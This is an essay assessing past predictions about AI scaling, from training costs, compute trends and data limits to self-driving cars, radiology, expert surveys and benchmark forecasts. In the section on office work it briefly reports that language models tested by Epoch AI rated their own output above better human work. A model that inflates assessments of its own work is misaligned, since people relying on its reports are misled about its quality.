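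Pesenti's claim about nine figures proved wrong in less than three years. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. Pesenti may have underestimated what investors would pay for. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI five months before he spoke, so OpenAI already had enough money for a nine-figure training run.

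It is harder to tell whether any training run has cost ten figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in mid-2024 that companies were already training models that cost about a billion dollars, but he didn't name any. Two years later, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4. These estimates include the cost of the hardware only for the share of its life that a run uses up. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of about 200,000 chips, which would cost about $6 billion at $30,000 each. Pesenti was wrong about nine figures. He was also wrong about ten if the full price of the hardware counts, but otherwise the question is still open.

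In July 2019 he had also correctly told a conference that companies would keep using more computing power but increase it more slowly, because growth of ten times a year was "just not possible" (VentureBeat (2019)). Epoch AI later found that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, with signs of a slowdown at the frontier around 2018. Spending on the largest runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so bigger budgets accounted for a little over half of the growth in compute, and cheaper computing and longer runs for the rest.

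### Why a small improvement costs so much

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three co-authors tried to estimate the future cost of scaling. They began with a theoretical minimum, which they derived in two steps.

The first step applies to statistical models in general. The typical error of a prediction falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so dividing the error by k takes k² times as many examples. The second step is about neural networks. Thompson and colleagues assumed that a network needs more parameters than it has examples, so the parameters must also grow k²-fold. The cost of training is roughly the number of parameters times the number of examples, which gives

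k² × k² = k⁴

To make the error ten times smaller, you would need at least 10,000 times the compute.

They used a simulation to show that flexible models need more data and computing. Only 10 of its 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model given just those 10 needed 15 examples. A model given all 1,000 needed 1,500 examples to do as well, or 175 with a penalty for using too many variables. The penalty saved a lot of data but much less computing.

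The assumption about parameters doesn't fit large language models, which train on more tokens than they have parameters. But the second step of the argument doesn't really depend on it. Under the Chinchilla recipe, parameters and data still grow in proportion, so training compute still rises with the square of the data.

Thompson and colleagues then examined actual results from 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and finding names in text. Few papers reported how many operations they had used, so the team also made a rougher estimate by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. They defined performance as one divided by the error. On ImageNet, with one guess per picture, the operation counts implied that compute rose with the ninth power of performance, and the rougher estimates implied about the fourteenth.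 For question answering the exponent was 7.7. For three of the other tests it was around 50, which mostly shows that scores had barely changed while the amount of computing grew.

With an exponent of 9, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine article by the same team, gives an example that roughly fits. By 2018 a network called NASNet-A had halved the error of the 2012 classifier using more than 1,000 times the compute, which implies an exponent of about 10. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase in compute, and the rest came from using more processors or running them for longer.

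The best ImageNet error in the 2020 paper was 11.5 per cent, at a training cost of about $1 million. For an error of 5 per cent, the steeper exponent gives

(11.5 / 5)¹⁴ = 2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000

The paper rounds this to 100,000 times the compute, or $100 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 9 instead of 14, the factor is about 1,800 and the cost is closer to $2 billion. The magazine article gives both the ninth power and the $100 billion figure without explaining that the $100 billion comes from an exponent of 14.

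### What happened to the ImageNet projection

Nobody has tested the projection down to 5 per cent, but Google's CoCa reached 9.0 per cent in May 2022. The formula implies that this should have taken (11.5/9)¹⁴, or about 31 times the compute, or about nine times with the exponent of 9. The leading system in the 2020 paper, Noisy Student, had trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 chips of the next generation, each with a little more than twice the peak speed. By these figures, CoCa used about 3.7 times as much compute as Noisy Student.

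The result was similar for another Google system, Meta Pseudo Labels. It reached an error rate of 9.8 per cent after 11 days on a machine the same size as Noisy Student's, so it used about 1.8 times as much computing as Noisy Student, whereas the formula implied about nine times as much. These figures compare hardware capacity, not operations actually performed, but they would have to be badly wrong for the projection to hold.

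When Thompson and colleagues updated their paper in 2022, they put the compute behind the 9 per cent result at about 10²³ operations, the same power of ten as for 11.5 per cent two years earlier. They had allowed for better algorithms, estimating that three years of improvements were worth a tenfold increase in compute, but their projections left these out. The update also changed the price of future progress a great deal:

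| Test | Target error | Estimated cost in 2020 | Estimated cost in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying pictures) | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| ImageNet | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO (finding objects in pictures) | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names in text) | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² |

The estimated cost of reaching the object-detection target fell from a quadrillion dollars to a million in two years. The estimate for question answering rose by a factor of 100,000, apparently because the update used a stricter measure that counts only exact matches. The team had also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about as well and put the cost of reaching a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet at $10¹⁹ in the 2020 version. The estimates can show that the trend is expensive, but they are too unstable to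 give a reliable figure.

The 2021 article suggested that if recent gains continued, the best systems would get down to 5 per cent error by 2025, and that reaching this level would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The gains did not continue. Later published records improved on CoCa by at most a point or two, and by 2025 nobody had come close to 5 per cent.

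Cost probably isn't the main reason for the pessimists' apparent success here. About 6 per cent of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, so a network could get its error down to 5 per cent only by reproducing some of the mistakes. That made 5 per cent a poor target regardless of cost, and the 1 per cent target made no sense. Researchers also had less reason to try once they could no longer learn much from an improvement of a few points on ImageNet.

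Thompson and colleagues never expected anyone to spend $100 billion on reaching such a milestone. They wrote that computational limits would make such milestones impossible "if current trajectories hold", and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or see progress stall. Their general warning was partly right, because more computing remained very important and efficiency improved a lot. Their specific projection was too pessimistic by a factor of about eight at the only point anyone can check. They also left generative language models out of the 2022 analysis, because tests of those models lack exact right answers, and so missed the area where companies were about to spend the most.

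### How long could compute keep growing?

Pesenti and Thompson were both reacting to a 2018 OpenAI analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. It argued that the trend could continue for several more years, because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and "absolute limits remain far away".

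Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how soon the money would run out. The largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost perhaps $10 million. Carey guessed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP. If the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even allowing for cheaper chips. At that rate a company would reach its limit in about four years and the government in five or six. A thousandfold improvement from specialised hardware would add three or four years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

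This was right as an upper limit, but the trend ended much sooner. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. (AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, which exaggerates the pause.) By then, a training run that kept up with the trend would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Companies were not yet willing to spend anywhere near Carey's limit.

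The optimists' predictions were less accurate on this question. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a US House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the growth in training compute to continue for five more years on proven hardware. At a doubling every three and a half months, the compute used in the largest run would have grown by a factor of about 145,000. GPT-4, released almost five years later, used roughly 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

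In *AI and Compute* (January 2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University extended the old trend line again. They calculated that a model on the trend at the end of 2021 would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $450 million at Google's prices. With the cost doubling every 3.4 months, it would pass the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson in May 2023 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. GDP of around $26 trillion is about 58,000 times $450 million, so reaching it would take just under 16 doublings, or four and a half years. Even if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027.

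Lohn and Musser's second limit was the supply of chips. They generously assumed that data centres received 35 million AI processors a year. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend would have needed all of them, running continuously for three years. Their third limit was congestion. A model too big for one chip has to be split across many, and the chips then spend much of their time passing results to each other. They called this arguably the main obstacle to making models bigger, and reported that some experts doubted transformers could be spread over many more processors than they already were.

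They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They were right. GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied. The first known model to pass 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3 in February 2025, three years later than the trend implied, and Grok 4, which came out that July, used about a thousandth of the compute the trend implied for that date. Congestion turned out to be a much less serious problem than they expected. The largest model they discussed had used 4,480 chips, and Grok 4's cluster had over forty times as many.

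Lohn and Musser also guessed the cost of GPT-4 before it existed. They imagined a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and arrived at $200 million. This was a good guess, since OpenAI spent more than $100 million and Epoch AI's estimate of the compute is about half of theirs. They were less accurate about why GPT-4 had not appeared yet. They thought OpenAI had turned from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 within seven months of their report.

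Lohn and Musser predicted that compute would keep growing, but more slowly, and that progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Many readers probably took "the trend will break" to mean that scaling was nearly over. Lohn and Musser were right about the trend and partly right about where progress would come from. Growth slowed from tenfold a year to four- to fivefold, which still multiplies compute more than a thousandfold in five years.

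It is less clear whether even that slower growth has continued. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and describes the growth as exponential. But by mid-2026 Grok 4 had held the record for about a year. Growth at the usual rate would have produced a run of more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations by then. Either companies have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs, or the growth has slowed again. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations suggests that growth has slowed, at least at one leading company.

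### When would the text run out?

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that language models would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

The researchers, most of them at Epoch AI, called their assumptions, which left out machine-written text and better use of data, unrealistic. Some of the staff, when polled, gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023 Amodei put the chance that scaling would stagnate for this reason at 10 per cent.

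The 2024 date was wrong. In June of that year, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a range of 2026 to 2032. The first forecast had counted about 10 trillion tokens of good text, roughly half from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could work better than the curated collections, and that a model can be trained on the same text several times with little loss.

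The new estimate is easy to reconstruct from the figures that Villalobos and colleagues give. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. This comes to about 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion once the calculation includes the uncertainty in each figure. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the text is good enough to use, and repetition can stretch it up to about fivefold. Taking 20 per cent and a factor of three,

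510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion

The largest datasets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would be 30 times larger in just under four years, which gives the team's central estimate of 2028.

Companies could also use up the text sooner by overtraining, which means training a small model on more text than the Chinchilla recipe calls for. Such a model costs more to train than one that follows the recipe, but less to run for millions of users. Meta overtrained one version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if everyone overtrained by a factor of 100, the stock of text would run out by 2025.

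Text has not run out, as far as anyone can tell from published figures. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, more than three times the stock of good text estimated in the 2022 forecast but about an eighth of the revised estimate. There is also enough text for much larger training runs. A run on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² operations, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token. The stock will have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by 2028, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

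The 2024 forecast is still open, as the period it covers has only just begun. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop at once even if the forecast proved right. Developers could keep enlarging their models without adding data, which would be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. They thought progress after 2030 would need new approaches, such as training on text written by AI, learning from images and video, or methods for learning more from each example. They expected at least some of these to work.

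### What did run short

Training costs were already limiting companies by 2020. OpenAI discovered a mistake in its work on GPT-3 but left it in because training the model again would have cost too much. For the same reason, DeepMind's researchers tried only one design for an important part of their *StarCraft II* program. Thompson's team also mentions a European supermarket chain that abandoned a deep-learning system that was much better at predicting sales, because its executives thought it would cost too much to train and run. The largest companies still built bigger models, but the expense limited how many they could try and who else could build them.

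Chips have been scarce for much of the period too. Lohn and Musser reported in early 2022 that graphics processors were selling for two or three times their retail price. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company was "out of GPUs" and had to release the model to subscribers in stages. By Epoch AI's estimate that year, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, only half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs. Those runs have therefore taken a growing share of the world's chips, which can't go on forever. Chip production will probably limit the growth of training compute more firmly than any of the budgets people guessed at in 2018.

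So far, the shortages have been of particular kinds of text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, and China plans to build national datasets by 2028 to compensate, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026). AI companies have also started buying used books in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports single orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and booksellers whose sales rose fivefold within months.

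Other companies pay experts to produce data that the web lacks. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how Snorkel AI went from selling tools for labelling data to selling finished datasets. Specialists set the standards, and software generates the rest of the data from those standards and a small number of real examples. The company's value tripled in a year to over $3.5 billion.

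Villalobos and colleagues suggested that spending would show when data had become the main bottleneck, because a real shortage of text should lead AI companies to spend more on data than on computing. So far, they have always spent far more on computing. The data company Snorkel AI, for example, is worth about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business took in during an average week in late 2025.

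## Predictions about self-driving cars, medical imaging and other systems in use

A company that can afford to train a model still has to make it reliable enough to sell. Some skeptics therefore focused less on test scores than on how neural networks would behave on roads and in hospitals, where a rare mistake can kill. Their forecasts have held up fairly well, though not quite as well as one of the most careful skeptics claims.

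### Why 99 per cent can be too low

In a 2022 essay for Nautilus, Marcus gave the example of a rabbit photo, where a labelling mistake would matter little. If photo-tagging software is right 99 per cent of the time, someone with 1,000 pictures gets ten wrong labels, which do no harm.

Suppose that a car has to make ten judgements per mile that matter for safety, such as whether a shape by the kerb is a child, and that one wrong judgement in 1,000 injures somebody. At 99 per cent accuracy, the car makes a mistake every ten miles and injures someone every 10,000. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. To match that rate, the car would have to judge correctly 99.96 per cent of the time. The assumptions about the car are invented, but any plausible ones would also require accuracy well above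 99 per cent.

The last fraction of a per cent is hard to gain because the remaining mistakes come from situations that are each very rare. If 10,000 kinds of odd situation each turn up once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, but after 100 million miles its developers will have an average of only one example of each. Marcus described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, so the human driver had to take over. The sign partly hid the person and wasn't where stop signs usually are.

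### Rodney Brooks's dated list

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a list of predictions about cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050.

Most of the entries have a "no earlier than" date, which he writes as NET. "NET 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it is right even if the event never happens. "BY 2027" means the event will happen by the end of 2027. A few entries have both dates, and others say "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

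A NET ("no earlier than") date is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so a forecaster can make one nearly safe by choosing a late year. Only one of the 18 entries about cars has a BY date. However, Brooks wanted to lower expectations, which were very high in the car industry. He kept a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due when he wrote *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and he counted none of them as fulfilled.

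The table gives his main entries with his own grades, up to his newest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Brooks's grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | NET 2022 | Waymo opened a service in a Phoenix suburb in 2020; big-city services followed from 2022 | Right | Right |
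| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo was in three when 2025 began | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 | Right, called early | Still open, almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere, in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" | Wrong, unless remote help disqualifies it |
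| Robots in regular use that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door | NET 2028 | Brooks had seen no plausible demonstration by mid-2026 | Right, called early | Still open, very likely right |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, which are deep learning | Right | Partly right |

Brooks also has a rule of thumb, given in his 2025 scorecard, that a robot needs at least ten years of improvement after the first laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9 per cent of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. In 1987 a German team's van drove itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway. Counting from then, the rule puts 99.9 per cent no earlier than 1997 and 99.9999 per cent no earlier than 2027, which fits the arrival of robotaxis surprisingly well. Counting from the first demonstrations in city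 traffic would give much later dates, so the rule's accuracy depends on which demonstration is chosen as the starting point.

### Where the grading is generous

In January 2025, Brooks added a grade called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't what the industry promised. He admitted that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, but objected that people still help the cars. Passengers can call an agent, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that customers leave open.

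Brooks raised this objection before his prediction failed. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* reproduces a comment from January 2019 in which he ruled out anyone operating the car remotely. But he acknowledges that Waymo's remote staff advise the cars and don't steer them.

He also applies the rule unevenly, which is the bigger problem. In the newest scorecard, he let services with remote help count toward the 50-city prediction because Waymo would fall far short of 50 cities anyway. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, it would have failed in 2024. Neither prediction has failed under the strict rule, but almost no prediction of this kind would, because a company could run taxis in every American city and still not count as long as it kept some remote advisers.

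Brooks also grades his prediction about the "next big thing" generously. He points out that language models took over the field in 2023, the earliest year he had predicted, and that their key paper was already out when he wrote the list, as he had said it would be. He concedes that he was lucky with the date and did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models. But the prediction was about something beyond deep learning, and he describes language models as the same sort of network with many more layers.

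Rodney Brooks explained in a comment under the original list that he expected the hype to move to a new "poster child", not that deep learning would go away. The hype did move, but he was slow to notice. In January 2021 he classed GPT-3 among the year's "overhyped stupidities". Two years later he wrote that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. The entry was misleading about whether scaling would stop working, because the next big thing turned out to be mostly a larger version of the last one.

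The date for the first driverless taxi service also changed, from NET 2022 in the original list to NET 2021 in the 2025 and 2026 scorecards. The new date is easier to satisfy, but the change is probably a copying mistake, and it doesn't affect the verdict. Brooks sometimes also grades himself harshly. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025 and marked this as too optimistic, although ChatGPT could by then draw on a user's earlier conversations.

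### Waymo's record

Marcus had warned that the driverless-car industry's bet on scaling would waste tens of billions of dollars if it did not lead to safe driving. For a while, events seemed to support his warning. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise suspended its service, and General Motors closed the service down in December 2024 after spending $10 billion.

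The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), written between those two events, suggested that skeptics might feel vindicated. It quoted Brooks warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, might come soon. No such winter came, and Waymo kept expanding.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The human rate includes a correction for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo puts at 32 per cent of the total. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison, since American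 drivers would cause only three or four in that distance.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that such comparisons take a lot of work, because American robotaxi companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and the crashes they report differ from those human drivers report.

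The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90 per cent. The IIHS found a 35 per cent reduction there, compared with 76 in Phoenix and 71 in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The analyses count different kinds of crash, which may explain part of the gap. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers on city streets, but nobody can yet give a firm figure for the difference.

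None of this covers freeways, because Waymo's figures for human drivers come from surface streets only. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents and made changes before resuming, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

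Roadworks are the kind of case skeptics had in mind, because cones and people with signs override the normal road layout. They are also common, not one-in-a-hundred-million events. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past miles may not apply to today's cars. He thinks robotaxis will have to be many times safer than human drivers to expand.

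A crash rate also misses failures that affect many cars at once. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, cars with the same software can all get stuck for the same reason. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

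### How much of this is scaling?

Waymo relies on much more than large networks. The system it announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidar units, which measure distances with laser pulses. The cars compare their sensor data with detailed maps that Waymo prepares in advance, and separate software checks the routes that the networks propose. The cars also request advice from remote staff, every few miles according to Brooks, though Waymo doesn't publish a figure.

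The neural networks in self-driving cars also matter, and they benefit from scale. Waymo researchers reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that their models get better at predicting how other road users will move as training compute increases. The improvement follows a power law, much as it does for language models' loss.

Tesla has come closer to relying on scaling alone, using cameras without lidar and large networks trained on its customers' driving. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but there were none that year. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, every Tesla taxi still had an employee on board or following in another car. This suggests that Waymo's extra equipment helps, but the comparison isn't controlled, because Waymo started working on driverless cars years before Tesla did.

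In end-to-end learning, one network does everything from camera image to steering. Brooks complained in 2025 that a "fetish" for this approach led engineers to leave out simple methods that work, such as calculating the time to a collision from how fast an object grows in the image. Waymo's record supports his preference for designs that combine learning with other methods. It lends less support to Marcus, who wanted more sophisticated reasoning, because lidar and maps mainly give the car better information.

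Marcus's warning was partly right. He made it conditional, so it could hardly have been entirely wrong. His description of the industry fits Tesla better than Waymo. The worry behind the warning proved unfounded for Waymo on city streets, but it is still somewhat justified on freeways.

### Radiologists

In radiology, the famous forecast was optimistic about deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

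In 2022 Marcus replied that no radiologist had lost their job to a machine. He argued for keeping people involved because a network may misread dirt on an image that a radiologist would recognise as a glitch, and because the systems of the time analysed images but could interpret little or none of the patient's written history. Brooks wrote in 2025 that "we need more radiologists than ever", although they do use deep-learning tools.

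Hinton's longer deadline has passed, and demand for radiologists has grown. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The best evidence on that narrower claim is a Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in Gommers and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer and highlighted suspicious areas, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest risk. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per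 cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI also cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total found either at screening or before the next one. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises the percentage even if just as many turn up later. With AI, 12 per cent fewer cancers turned up later, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

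Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, and following it would have made a shortage worse. His claim about images was partly right, since software can now take over much of the second reader's work, but the trial did not test whether software could also replace the first reader.

### Office work and the next forecast

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six language models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by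 people. They did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

This is a small test by one employer, and 82 per cent would have been hard to imagine in 2022. But it illustrates why a benchmark score can be a poor guide to whether a system can do a job. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor blamed bad forecasts partly on this gap. Machine learning had mostly been used in areas like advertising, where failures did little harm, so its researchers were used to calling a problem solved once they got a good laboratory score. In medicine and driving, they wrote, "The last 10% is 90% of the effort." They compared the claim that AI would make professions obsolete to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of journalists,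 which fairly describes what went wrong with Hinton's advice.

Neural-network researchers had heard for decades that their methods could not do certain tasks, and had often proved the skeptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued that this history had taught researchers to dismiss every new doubt, including well-founded ones about predicting crime or job performance. Proving skeptics wrong about image recognition is not evidence that a network can predict who will commit a crime, because that depends on events that haven't happened yet.

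This is sound, and it applies equally to skeptics. Brooks told his readers to remember the failed promises about cars whenever they heard that language models would soon take people's jobs. That is the same kind of inference in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that deep learning worked well in "a limited set of domains and tasks", and that set has since grown to include programming and research mathematics. It is more useful to ask how much harm a mistake would do and how easily anyone could catch it. Faulty proofs are easy to catch because a proof checker rejects them automatically, whereas noticing that a report has missed its most important finding takes an experienced reader.

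## Expert surveys, forecasting contests and public bets

Marcus, LeCun and Brooks are well known for their opinions, which may not have been typical of their field. In May and June 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the results include only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified.

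One statement was directly about scaling: given computing power and data "that could come to exist this century", "scaled-up implementations of established ..." would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. On average, they guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, and this gap between actual and predicted agreement was the largest in the survey.

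The sample was biased. Americans made up 58 per cent of it but only 35 per cent of the main professional association, nearly three-quarters of respondents were academics, and many had found the survey through Twitter. But these biases probably can't explain the gap. If 47 per cent of the field had agreed with the statement, its opponents would have to have been over four times as likely as its supporters to take part.

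The statement was also extreme. A researcher could reject it and still expect scaling to keep working for decades, and 57 per cent thought that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The typical view was therefore that scaling would be insufficient. Whether that is right is still an open question, because the statement covers the whole century and a single unsolved problem would make it false.

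About half of respondents went further and said that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning, or strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. That looks doubtful now, since chatbots translate, summarise and answer questions without any built-in grammar. Thirty per cent expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, with funding and jobs down by at least half from their peak, but there was no sign of one by late 2026.

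A survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), found similar doubts about a different goal, AGI. Of its 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve it, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies.

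The two results, 83 and 76 per cent, do not show that skepticism fell. The first survey was about practical language problems and the second about general intelligence, which is a harder goal and is defined differently by different people. "Current approaches" had also changed, because by 2025 they included reasoning models. It is also not yet known whether the majority view in the AAAI survey is correct.

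### Forecasts of test scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how models would do on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems without multiple-choice options. The best model at the time scored about 7 per cent on it. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022, a figure repeated in *AI's bewildering rate of change*, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent.

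That miss was so large partly by chance, because Google announced Minerva's score on 30 June, the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best published score was still about 7 per cent, slightly below the forecast. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, though by less. They expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57 per cent, and it reached 68. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of robustness, which measures how well a model performs on altered inputs.

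The forecasters expected continued progress but underestimated its speed. They predicted that the MATH score would almost double in a year and reach 52 per cent by 2025, whereas a scaling skeptic predicting a plateau would have kept it near 7 per cent. Steinhardt had been surprised that their 2025 forecast was so high, and wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that he and the experts he had talked to had underestimated progress too. A reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In* suggested that a better starting point would be to check how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year.

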